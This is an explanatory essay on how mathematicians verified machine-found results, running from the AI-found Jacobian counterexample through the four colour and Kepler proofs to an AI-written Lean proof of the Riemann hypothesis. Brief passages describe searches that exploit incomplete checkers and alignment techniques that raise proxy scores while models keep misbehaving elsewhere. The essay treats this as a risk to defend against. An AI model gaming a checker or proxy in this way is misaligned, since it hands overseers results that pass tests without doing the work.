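# How scientists have validated machine-discovered solutions they could not have devised

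## Finding a result and checking it

A machine-found result is a proof, design, program, prediction or method that a computer search or an AI system produced before any person had thought of it. Examples include mathematical proofs, the shapes of proteins, antennas and chip layouts. The people who judged these results often could not have produced them, and sometimes could not see why they worked. They were still able to accept many and reject others because checking an answer can take much less work than finding one.

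Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school contest from about 1960 that gave him five minutes, without a calculator, to factor 8,051. Dividing by every candidate up to about 90 would have worked, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to see that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Someone who already has the two factors can check them with one multiplication. Pomerance's general lesson is that mathematicians can use a factoring method without a proof that it always works, because anyone can test the factor it produces. The test is valid even if the factor came from a program full of bugs.

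Nobody has proved that this gap between finding and checking has to exist. Every problem whose answers are quick to check may also have a quick solution method that people have missed. This is the informal version of P versus NP, an open problem in theoretical computer science. Lance Fortnow's post in Computational Complexity, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), describes it as the notion that everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable.

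### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 an AI model found an answer to a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Like the factorization 83 × 97, the answer was hard to find but easy to check.

A polynomial map of three-dimensional space turns three numbers (x, y, z) into three new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It moves points around in space, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible at close range, meaning that neighbouring points land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

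A map can be reversible near every point without being reversible overall. Similarly, when tape is wound around a pipe, no small piece of it folds, but distant parts of it overlap. The conjecture was, in effect, that polynomial maps with a constant determinant never do this. This is easy to see in one dimension, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a straight line. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces an early version of the conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and the modern one to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. In 1998 Stephen Smale included it in a list of 18 major problems for the coming century.

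On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. He had used the company's model Claude Fable 5, after the Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem. Outsiders learned little about how the model got there, though a footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) mentions that an encouraging prompt helped. The post did contain the map, which turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

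- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Confirming the counterexample takes two computations. One shows that different points map to the same point. At both of the points below with x = 1 and x = −1, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the rest is arithmetic with fractions.

| Starting point | First number | Second number | Third number |
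|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

All three points go to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo that, since it would have to send one point back to three places.

The other computation is the determinant. It starts from a three-by-three grid of the rates at which each output changes with each input. Where x = 0, the grid is short enough to print:

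| | change with x | change with y | change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second number | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| Third number | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The determinant adds and subtracts products that take one entry from each row and each column. Here every product contains a zero except 1 × 1 × 2, which is subtracted, so the determinant is −2 whatever y and z are. For other values of x there are more terms to multiply out, but the extra ones cancel, so the determinant is −2 everywhere. The z² terms, for instance, have coefficients of 18, −27 and 9 times x⁴(1 + xy)⁴, which add up to zero.

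In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao explains why such a map is hard to find by chance. The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. For it to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero (the post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip). Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao judges it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find an example.

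Checking the result took only hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that someone had verified it in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it again in another proof assistant, Isabelle. They also showed that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

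The check was short partly because the conjecture was false, and a single map is enough to refute a claim about all maps. If the conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof covering every map, because no number of examples that fit the conjecture would have established it.

### Following a result, checking it, or neither

On 20 July, mathematicians knew that the map worked but not why. Mathew told Roytburg that "one can check out that it's correct," but it would be nice to "tell a story." Checking the map is enough to establish that the conjecture is false, though a mathematician may want more. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, compared the result to a tablet from heaven bearing the news that cancer can be cured.

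*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine* (2026) credits Andy Jiang with a geometric explanation one day after the announcement. Jiang also used AI to find it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that David Speyer gave another explanation on 23 July, and builds further examples from Speyer's explanation.

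Tao's version begins by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, so one can get it in three ways, depending on which factor is used as the linear polynomial. These three ways give the three colliding points. If the linear and quadratic polynomials never share a root, a small change cannot swap their roles, and the multiplication stays locally reversible. The hard part is to restrict the multiplication to a three-dimensional slice so that the starting space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found one type of slice that works and verified it in coordinates, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it, so even an expert who can follow every line may not see why this step works.

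In September, Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, published a more elementary reconstruction of Alpöge's map in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He started from the fact that no component of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. The third component of Alpöge's map is such a product, x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which gives a second way to see that the map is not reversible. Van den Essen chose a simple product of this kind, x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z), as one component and gave the other two unknown coefficients. He then required the determinant to be constant, making the simplest choice at each step. The last unknown must satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is −2/3. The resulting map is Alpöge's, up to a rescaling of the coordinates.

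People can now follow this result line by line, but that does not mean it was easy to find. They had failed to find it for 87 years. Van den Essen already had Alpöge's map when he chose where to begin, and he had at first assumed that extending the two-variable polynomial x + x²y to a three-dimensional example was too much to hope for.

Sometimes people can neither follow a result nor check it. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, gives the example of chess engines. Grandmasters study engine moves that they cannot fully understand, and they trust them because the engines are clearly stronger than any human player. Often a person could not confirm by calculation that a particular move was best. The engine's thousands of wins are evidence of its strength, but only indirect evidence about any single move. Chess also has fixed rules and clear results, whereas Carter points out that scientific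 work may change the concepts people use to describe the world. An AI system with a good record on old questions might then produce kinds of answers that its record does not cover.

### What a check needs

Alpöge's post could persuade people overnight because mathematicians had long agreed on exactly what a counterexample must do. An exact statement of what a result must achieve is called a specification. This one requires a map that has a constant non-zero determinant and is not reversible. If either requirement were dropped, a trivial map would qualify. The map that leaves every point in place has a constant non-zero determinant, and the map that sends every point to zero is not reversible.

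The post also included the colliding points, which made the result easier to check. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues call this kind of addition a certificate or witness, meaning data delivered with an answer that lets a user easily verify that the answer is right without trusting the program that produced it. Given only the map, a sceptic would have had to search for a collision or notice that the third component factors.

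The sceptic still has to trust the checker. In slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn notes that people can verify the checker itself because it is a simple program and usually rests on simpler mathematics than the search does. With a proof assistant, the sceptic mainly has to trust the kernel, the small part of the software on which every verdict depends. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that translating an informal problem into a formal one can introduce errors unless a user verifies the translation. Ramos and colleagues addressed one such risk. Their code defines rates of change by manipulating symbols, and before relying on these they proved that they match the derivatives of ordinary calculus.

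A search can also exploit a checker's faults. Mehlhorn's slides use sorting to show how a checker can be incomplete. A sorting program must return the items it received, and must return them in order. Confirming the order takes one pass down the list, while confirming that the items are the same is as hard as sorting. A checker that tests only the order will accept a program that returns an empty list. A human programmer would be unlikely to write such a program by accident, but a search that generates millions of programs and keeps whatever passes may well find it before it finds a real sorting method. Small faults in the checker therefore matter more as the search becomes more intensive. The usual defences are to fix the specification before the search begins, to keep some tests hidden from it, and to run a second checker that played no part in selecting the answer.

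Often people can't write an exact specification or can't measure the property that matters, so they measure a proxy instead, such as an engine's wins in place of the soundness of its moves. A proxy has the same weakness as the lazy checker, because a search can raise the score without improving what the score was meant to track.

Scientists have met these demands with several kinds of evidence:

- Proof checking: people or a proof assistant go through every step of an argument.
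- Complete testing: a computer tries the result on every case that the specification covers.
- Physical measurement: engineers build the design and measure what it does.
- Blind prediction: the predictor submits an answer before anyone could have told it the measured one.
- Independent replication: other people try to obtain the same result from the published method.
- Held-out tests: examiners score the result on cases that they kept from the system that produced it.

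All of them now bear on a newer kind of machine-found result, the alignment technique, which is a method for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. AI companies have begun asking AI systems to invent such techniques because models are changing faster than a limited number of human specialists can study them, and because automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and run the experiments themselves, can try many ideas at once. Cornelio and colleagues describe the resulting problem across science, which is that hypotheses arrive faster than experts can verify them. Verification is especially difficult in alignment because nobody knows how to write out “behaves as its developers intend” for every situation a model might meet, whereas a condition like “the determinant is −2” is exact. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as how often a model misbehaves on a set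 of test questions, and a technique may improve that number while the model goes on misbehaving elsewhere.

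## Computer proofs too long for people to check

A single example disproved the Jacobian conjecture, but a proof that something never happens has to cover every case, and there may be more cases than people can read. Mathematicians faced this problem with three theorems, on colouring maps (1976), packing spheres (1998) and right-angled triangles with whole-number sides (2016). The theorems have short, exact statements, so everybody agreed on what a proof had to show, but part of each proof was a computation that nobody could follow in full. Doubts about the first proof lasted about two decades, and the second was not fully checked until sixteen years later. The third came with a certificate that a simple program could check straight away.

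### The smallest map that needs five colours

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties different. He asked whether this was true of every map in which each country is in one piece. Countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border. If meeting at a point were enough, a map divided like a sliced pie would need a different colour for every slice. The question stayed open until July 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that relied on computer programs, which a graduate student, John Koch, had helped them write.

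Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the plan of the proof back to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a faulty version in 1879. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries. Kempe set out to show that this smallest counterexample could not exist, and he began with what it could not contain. One of the simplest cases is a country with exactly three neighbours:

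1. Suppose the smallest counterexample contains a country T whose only neighbours are A, B and C.
2. Erase the border between T and A, which merges them into one country. The new map has one country fewer, so four colours are enough for it.
3. Colour the new map, then put the border back. Every country except T keeps its colour.
4. A, B and C have at most three colours between them, so T can take a fourth.

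Four colours now cover the whole map, which was supposed to need five. The smallest counterexample therefore has no country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries, or configuration, reducible if an argument like this shows that the smallest counterexample cannot contain it.

A country with four neighbours is harder to colour, because the neighbours may use all four colours. Suppose they are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it. Consider the chain of all countries connected to the red neighbour through red and blue countries alone. If this chain does not include the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the country in the middle. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. The chain of green and yellow countries that starts at the green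 neighbour then cannot reach the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along it frees green.

Kempe also knew that every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer. The proof need only consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. For these maps, Euler's formula relating corners, borders and countries implies that the average number of neighbours is 6 − 12/F, where F is the number of countries. This average is below six, so some country has at most five neighbours. Mathematicians call a list of configurations unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them, so Kempe's list of four (a country with two, three, four or five neighbours) is unavoidable. If every configuration on an unavoidable list is also reducible, the theorem follows, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of them, and no smallest counterexample can contain a reducible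 configuration.

Kempe's argument failed for a country with five neighbours. He used two colour swaps to free a colour for it, but Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that one swap can interfere with the other. Later mathematicians looked for larger configurations to replace the single country with five neighbours.

Heinrich Heesch of Hannover found a way to produce unavoidable lists, which Haken named discharging. In Scientific American's *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem* (1977), Appel and Haken illustrate it with a small example. Consider only maps in which every country has at least five neighbours, since Kempe's argument covers the rest. Give a country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. Euler's formula makes the charges add up to 12, and only countries with five neighbours start with positive charge. Now let each of these pass a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that itself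 has seven or more neighbours. The total is still 12, so some country must end up positive. There are few ways for this to happen:

- A country with five neighbours keeps some charge only if it touches a country with five or six.
- A country with six neighbours starts at zero and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1, so it needs charge from at least six of its neighbours. Two of those six must touch each other, and both have five neighbours.
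- A country with eight starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, so it stays negative, as do larger ones.

Every such map therefore contains a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six. These two configurations form an unavoidable list, but neither is reducible, so the list does not settle the colouring question. Appel and Haken kept changing the rules for moving charge until a computer could show that every configuration on the resulting list was reducible.

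To test a configuration, their program went through the colourings of the ring of countries around it and looked for a way to extend each one to the inside, either directly or after Kempe's colour swaps. In 1913 George Birkhoff had analysed a group of four countries inside a ring of six, which has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of them extend inwards directly and the other fifteen do so after swaps. A ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 such colourings. According to Wilson, Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take one person about five years of 40-hour weeks.

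### 1,482 configurations and 800 mistakes

Published accounts disagree about the length of the list of configurations. The preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. Appel and Haken then removed repeats and any configuration that contained another, and the version they published in December 1977 had 1,482. They later reduced the list to 1,405. Other authors give 1,476 or 1,478, but 1,482 is the number Appel and Haken gave for the final proof.

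Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem took 1,200 hours on three computers. The computers tested more than 2,000 configurations, and people analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge (discharging). A program had earlier done the discharging too, and Appel and Haken recall that its strategies were often much cleverer than those they would have tried. They dropped the program in 1975 because they had to rewrite it every time they changed the method.

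Appel was about to leave for France, so the families had five weeks to check the proof. His daughter Laurel went through 700 pages in a month and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring, because if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, others could usually take its place, so one fault would not invalidate the proof. In *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton (2009) remembers Haken telling him the same thing before a talk at Yale, and compares the proof to a bridge built stronger than it needs to be.

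The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* chose referees who knew the problem well. Jean Mayer worked through the discharging argument with Appel in Montpellier. Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof of his own, took the reducibility part, and the referees checked its computations with an independent program. Later Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, checked about 40 percent of the discharging part in the one year allowed for his master's thesis and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to fix. Thomas (1998), in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, calls this the most comprehensive effort to verify the proof that he knew of. Nobody has found a serious error since, but for years this was weak evidence that the proof was correct, because so few people had looked. Appel and Haken wrote in 1986 that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail.

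### Objections to the proof

People distrusted different parts of the four-color proof. In *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science, 1977-2017*, Andrew Appel retells a story about a lecture that Haken's son Armin gave at Berkeley. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

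Another complaint was that the proof explained nothing. The mathematician Ian Stewart, quoted by Wilson, wrote that the answer appears as "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the only reason anyone could give for why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations exists was the list itself. *On the Four Color Problem* objects that the proof does not show why the answer is four. According to Lipton, Paul Cohen argued at a Royal Society meeting in 2004 that a proof's role is to give insight, not to check that something is true. The complaint is fair, given what mathematicians want from a proof, but it gives no reason to think that the theorem is false.

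In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed the meaning of "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a competent person can go through it and see that each step holds. Nobody had done this for the reducibility part. Mathematicians believed it because a computer had printed a result and they had reasons to think that the computer and its program worked. Tymoczko called this an experiment, though perhaps a very reliable one. Because its authority came from evidence about a physical device, he argued, the four colour theorem would be the first piece of mathematics that people knew partly from experience. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose results are so good that colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. People have better grounds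 for relying on computers than the Martians have for relying on Simon, but both accept a step they have not checked themselves.

The objection also appeared outside philosophy. *Four Color Map Problem* (2000), an article for mathematics teachers, reports that mathematicians were still calling the computer's output the results of an "experiment".

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that ordinary proofs rest on experience too, because a mathematician doing a long calculation trusts memory, notation and attention. The mathematician Ted Swart, who had worked on the problem, added that people get tired and computers do not. These replies count against the idea that the 1976 proof introduced a wholly new kind of knowledge. On these accounts, confidence in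 a long proof still depends partly on how reliable the checker is, whether a person or a machine, and people can measure and improve that reliability.

### A second proof, written to be checked

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the Appel and Haken proof and soon gave up. They explain in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996) that checking reducibility would have meant a lot of programming and typing in descriptions of 1,478 graphs by hand, and this was not the part that people doubted most. They decided that it would be easier, and more fun, to make their own proof on the same plan, which took them a year.

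| Proof | Configurations | Rules for moving charge | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1977 | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1996 | 633 | 32 | 14 |
| Steinberger, 2009 | 2,822 | 42 | 16 |

The last row describes *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009), which used a longer list so that every configuration would pass the simplest test of reducibility.

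The shorter list helped, but the greater change was in how people could check the work. Appel and Haken had done their discharging by hand. Robertson and colleagues wrote the longest part of theirs as about 13,000 lines in a formal language. A person can verify any one of these lines, though probably not all of them, and a computer could check them all in about twenty minutes. Checking reducibility took about three hours on a workstation. The team used two independent programs for this, and both computed intermediate numbers so that they could be compared step by step. The team also put the programs and data online. Two of Thomas's students then checked the computer work independently, one for each half of the proof, and a student of Bojan Mohar's confirmed both halves with new programs.

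Comparing two programs' intermediate numbers is a stronger test than comparing their final answers. A broken program that always answered "reducible" would agree with a correct one on all 633 configurations, because all of them are reducible, but it would be unlikely to produce the same intermediate numbers.

Robertson and colleagues conceded that they had not proved their compiler correct or their hardware infallible. They thought this mattered little in practice, since the same computer error would have had to appear on every machine, compiler and operating system they used. Mistakes in the programs were a more serious worry. Gonthier (2008), in *Formal Proof*, points out that running the same code many times is weak evidence, because it cannot reveal programmers' mistakes, the most common source of "computer" error.

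### How a proof assistant works

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, dealt with this in 2005 by putting the entire proof into Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq.

The design of such programs goes back to Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. The kernel of an LCF-style system is a small set of functions, each of which carries out one rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The programming language ensures that only these functions can create an object of the type "theorem". Users write larger programs, called tactics, that search for proofs or fill in routine steps. Tactics may be long and complicated and contain many bugs, but they can produce theorems only by calling the kernel's functions, which return no theorem when a rule does not apply. A bug in a tactic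 can therefore waste a user's time, but it cannot produce a false theorem, and neither can an error in a proof from a stranger or an AI model.

Coq achieves the same result differently. The user and the tactics build a complete proof as a piece of data, and the kernel checks it much as a compiler checks a program for errors such as adding a number to a word. In Coq's logic, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks that the implication is used properly by checking that the function receives the right kind of input.

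Coq can also compute inside a proof. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel evaluates the left side and checks that it matches the right. Gonthier used this to write a reducibility program inside Coq. He proved once that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible, and after that he only had to run it. A ring of fourteen can involve about 20 million cases, yet its formal proof is a few lines long because the kernel does the computation. Gonthier could not have finished the correctness proof if a programming mistake had allowed the program to pass a configuration that was not reducible.

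He had begun in 2000 with only part of the 1990s code. After proving that the code met its specification, he still had to establish whether the specification was right. He saw no way to do this except to formalise everything, text as well as programs. That meant replacing pictures and what mathematicians call folklore, facts that everyone in a field believes but nobody has written out.

### What Gonthier left for people to read

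The kernel does not check what the formal statement means, so it can miss mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of "adjacent" had included countries that touch only at a corner, the statement would have been false and the kernel would have rejected any attempted proof. A definition of "map" that no map satisfied would have been worse, because the theorem would have been true only for lack of any maps to apply to, and the kernel would still have accepted the proof.

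So people still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Gonthier's first complete theorem was about hypermaps, a way of describing a map by three functions on a finite set of points, and a sceptic would have had to get through some 5,000 lines to see that it was about colouring maps at all. He therefore went on to prove the theorem for ordinary regions of the plane. The statement now rests on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. The definitions are close to what a careful person would write in English:

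- A map is a collection of regions of the plane that do not overlap, and each region is connected and open (it does not include its own border).
- A corner is a point that lies in, or on the edge of, at least three regions.
- Two regions are adjacent if their edges share a point that is not a corner.

Gonthier writes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that people can read the proof's other 60,000 or so lines "for insight or even entertainment" but need not review them.

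Trust in the result also depends on the processor, the operating system, the compiler and Coq itself. None of these was made for the four colour theorem, and people test all of them every day on other work. A separate checker can also verify Coq's proof data. Kernels sometimes have bugs, as Lean's did in 2026, but a bug affects many users, any of whom may run into it.

This does not refute Tymoczko, because nobody has surveyed the billion or so cases. But people can survey the statement and, in principle, the rules that the kernel applies. The remaining experiment is a test of general-purpose tools, which mathematicians had already been testing for years before Gonthier used them.

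### The Kepler conjecture and Flyspeck

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pile of oranges on a fruit stall, which fills π/√18, or about 74 percent, of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it with his student Samuel Ferguson. As in the four colour proof, Hales assumed that a counterexample exists and examined what must happen in some small part of it. He reduced the possible clusters of neighbouring spheres to about 5,000 plane graphs and used a computer to show that none could produce a packing denser than Kepler's.

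Hales's computations were harder to trust than those for map colouring. Thomas notes that the four colour programs use only whole numbers, so rounding errors cannot arise. Hales had to prove inequalities about real numbers, so his programs kept a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Rounding could widen the range between them but never exclude the true value.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. According to Lipton, MacPherson told the Royal Society meeting in 2004 that the theoretical part had been through ordinary refereeing while the computer part had "resisted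 all efforts at checking by humans". The 99 percent figure expressed the referees' confidence after finding the parts they could examine sound. It was not a calculated probability, and readers could learn little from it about the parts the referees could not examine. The *Annals* published the theoretical argument in 2005, and a fuller account appeared elsewhere the next year.

In 2003 Hales started Flyspeck, a project to settle the matter with a formal proof, and it finished in August 2014. Hales and 21 colleagues (2017) describe the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Most of the proof is in HOL Light, an LCF-style proof assistant with a kernel of a few hundred lines. Verifying the inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The statement a reader has to accept as the meaning of "Kepler conjecture" is again short. For any packing of spheres of radius 1, the number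 of centres within distance r of a fixed point is at most πr³/√18 plus some constant times r². The extra term allows for spheres near the edge and matters less as r grows.

People working on the project found things that the referees had not. In 2006 Tobias Nipkow, Gertrud Bauer and Paula Schultz used a different proof assistant, Isabelle, to confirm that Hales's list of graphs was complete. They also found that only 2,771 of its 5,128 graphs were needed. In 2010 Hales and several colleagues published a list of corrections to the original text. None of the corrections overturned the theorem, so the referees had been right to be confident in it, although they had no way to show this.

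Flyspeck has one weak point that Gonthier's proof does not. It used Isabelle to establish the list of graphs and HOL Light for the rest of the proof, so the HOL Light theorem takes the list as an assumption. People had to check that the assumption meant the same thing in both systems.

### A certificate of 200 terabytes

Some right-angled triangles have whole-number sides, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5². In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that this can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

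The colouring itself is enough to prove the result for 7,824, because a few lines of code can confirm that each of the 9,465 triples contains both colours. But proving the result for 7,825 requires ruling out more than 10^2,355 colourings.

Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a list of short conditions, two for each triple. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives "at least one of 3, 4 and 5 is red" and "at least one of 3, 4 and 5 is blue". They split the search into about a million parts and gave these to a solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy all the conditions at once. The search took two days on 800 processor cores. Solvers are complicated programs with many shortcuts for speed, and a bug could make one miss a solution, so they had theirs record each new condition it deduced. A checking program then has to confirm only that each one follows from the earlier ones.

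A made-up example with two numbers, a and b, shows how it does this. Take four conditions:

- a or b is red.
- a is red or b is blue.
- a is blue or b is red.
- a or b is blue.

Suppose the first line of the solver's record is "a is red". To test it, the checker assumes that a is blue. The first condition then forces b to be red and the second forces it to be blue, which is impossible, so the checker accepts the line. With a red, the third condition forces b to be red and the fourth forces it to be blue. The checker reached this second contradiction without assuming anything, so no colouring exists.

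At each line, the checker follows forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction, without guessing or searching, so the program can be short even when the record is enormous. The format also allows a few lines that do not follow from earlier ones but cannot remove the last solution. For example, a line can fix the colour of one number, because swapping red and blue throughout a solution gives another solution. The checker can verify these lines with a simple test too. The full record came to almost 200 terabytes, but the checker could work through it part by part, discarding conditions it no longer needed. A further proof confirmed that the million parts covered every colouring. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can rebuild the full record.

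This certificate does not show that the conditions state Graham's problem correctly or that the checker is sound. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later used Coq to state the problem in its ordinary form and prove that the conditions match it. They also repeated the check with a program they had proved correct in Coq.

### Which errors each check can catch

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
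|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the program | Passing hardware faults, damaged files, some compiler faults if the machine is different | Mistakes in the program or the mathematics |
| Rewriting the program | Mistakes that only one of the programmers made | Mistakes in the mathematics that both programs follow |
| Refereeing | Gaps and false steps in the written argument | Slips among thousands of similar cases, and anything inside a computation |
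| Formal checking | Any step that does not follow, in the text or the code | A statement that means the wrong thing, or a fault in the kernel |

In 1971, a repeated computation undid an apparent proof of the four colour theorem. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had found that the theorem would follow if one particular configuration passed the simplest test of reducibility. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that had passed, but Shimamoto asked for a new check anyway. Rumours of a proof were already spreading when the 26-hour computation showed that the configuration failed.

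Appel and Haken replaced any configuration that their program could not show to be reducible, so a fault in the program could also have affected which configurations ended up on the list. If the program had wrongly passed certain configurations, they would have tended to accumulate on the list, and rerunning the program would have passed them again. The referees' separate program protected against this because it had played no part in choosing the list.

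Refereeing is the only one of the four methods in which someone asks whether the argument makes sense as a whole. It is also slow and uneven. Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's proof by this kind of check, but only after the proof had been in print for eleven years, even though it was short enough for anyone to read.

Formal checking covers more of a proof than the other methods do, but for these theorems it also took the most work. The 1990s proof of the four-colour theorem took a year to write and a few hours to rerun. Referees spent about four years on the Kepler proof. Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem took about five years, and Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, took eleven. Reducibility, the part that no person could check, was the easiest for Gonthier to formalise and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory, which mathematicians had been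 content to explain with pictures, took a few years.

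## Machine-written proofs of 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis

Sixteen years passed between Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and a version that a computer could check from start to finish. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that existed only in computer-checkable form. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, with no paper that a mathematician could read. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. They did not need to understand the argument, but they first had to rule out several ways in which code that Lean accepts can mislead people.

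### What Alpöge proved

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of chance. Suppose that every large number x had a 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the other numbers. The sum of these chances up to n would be the expected number of primes up to n. The hypothesis is that the actual number never differs from this by much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, and √n is 1,000.

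Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis through the zeta function. For real numbers s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the function extends in a standard way to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on one vertical line in the complex plane. If any of these other zeros were off the line, estimates of the number of primes would have larger errors.

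Alpöge's code proves this and four related theorems. One is the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to count the primes ending in a particular digit, among other things. Alpöge said at first that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long and too unreadable to post. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

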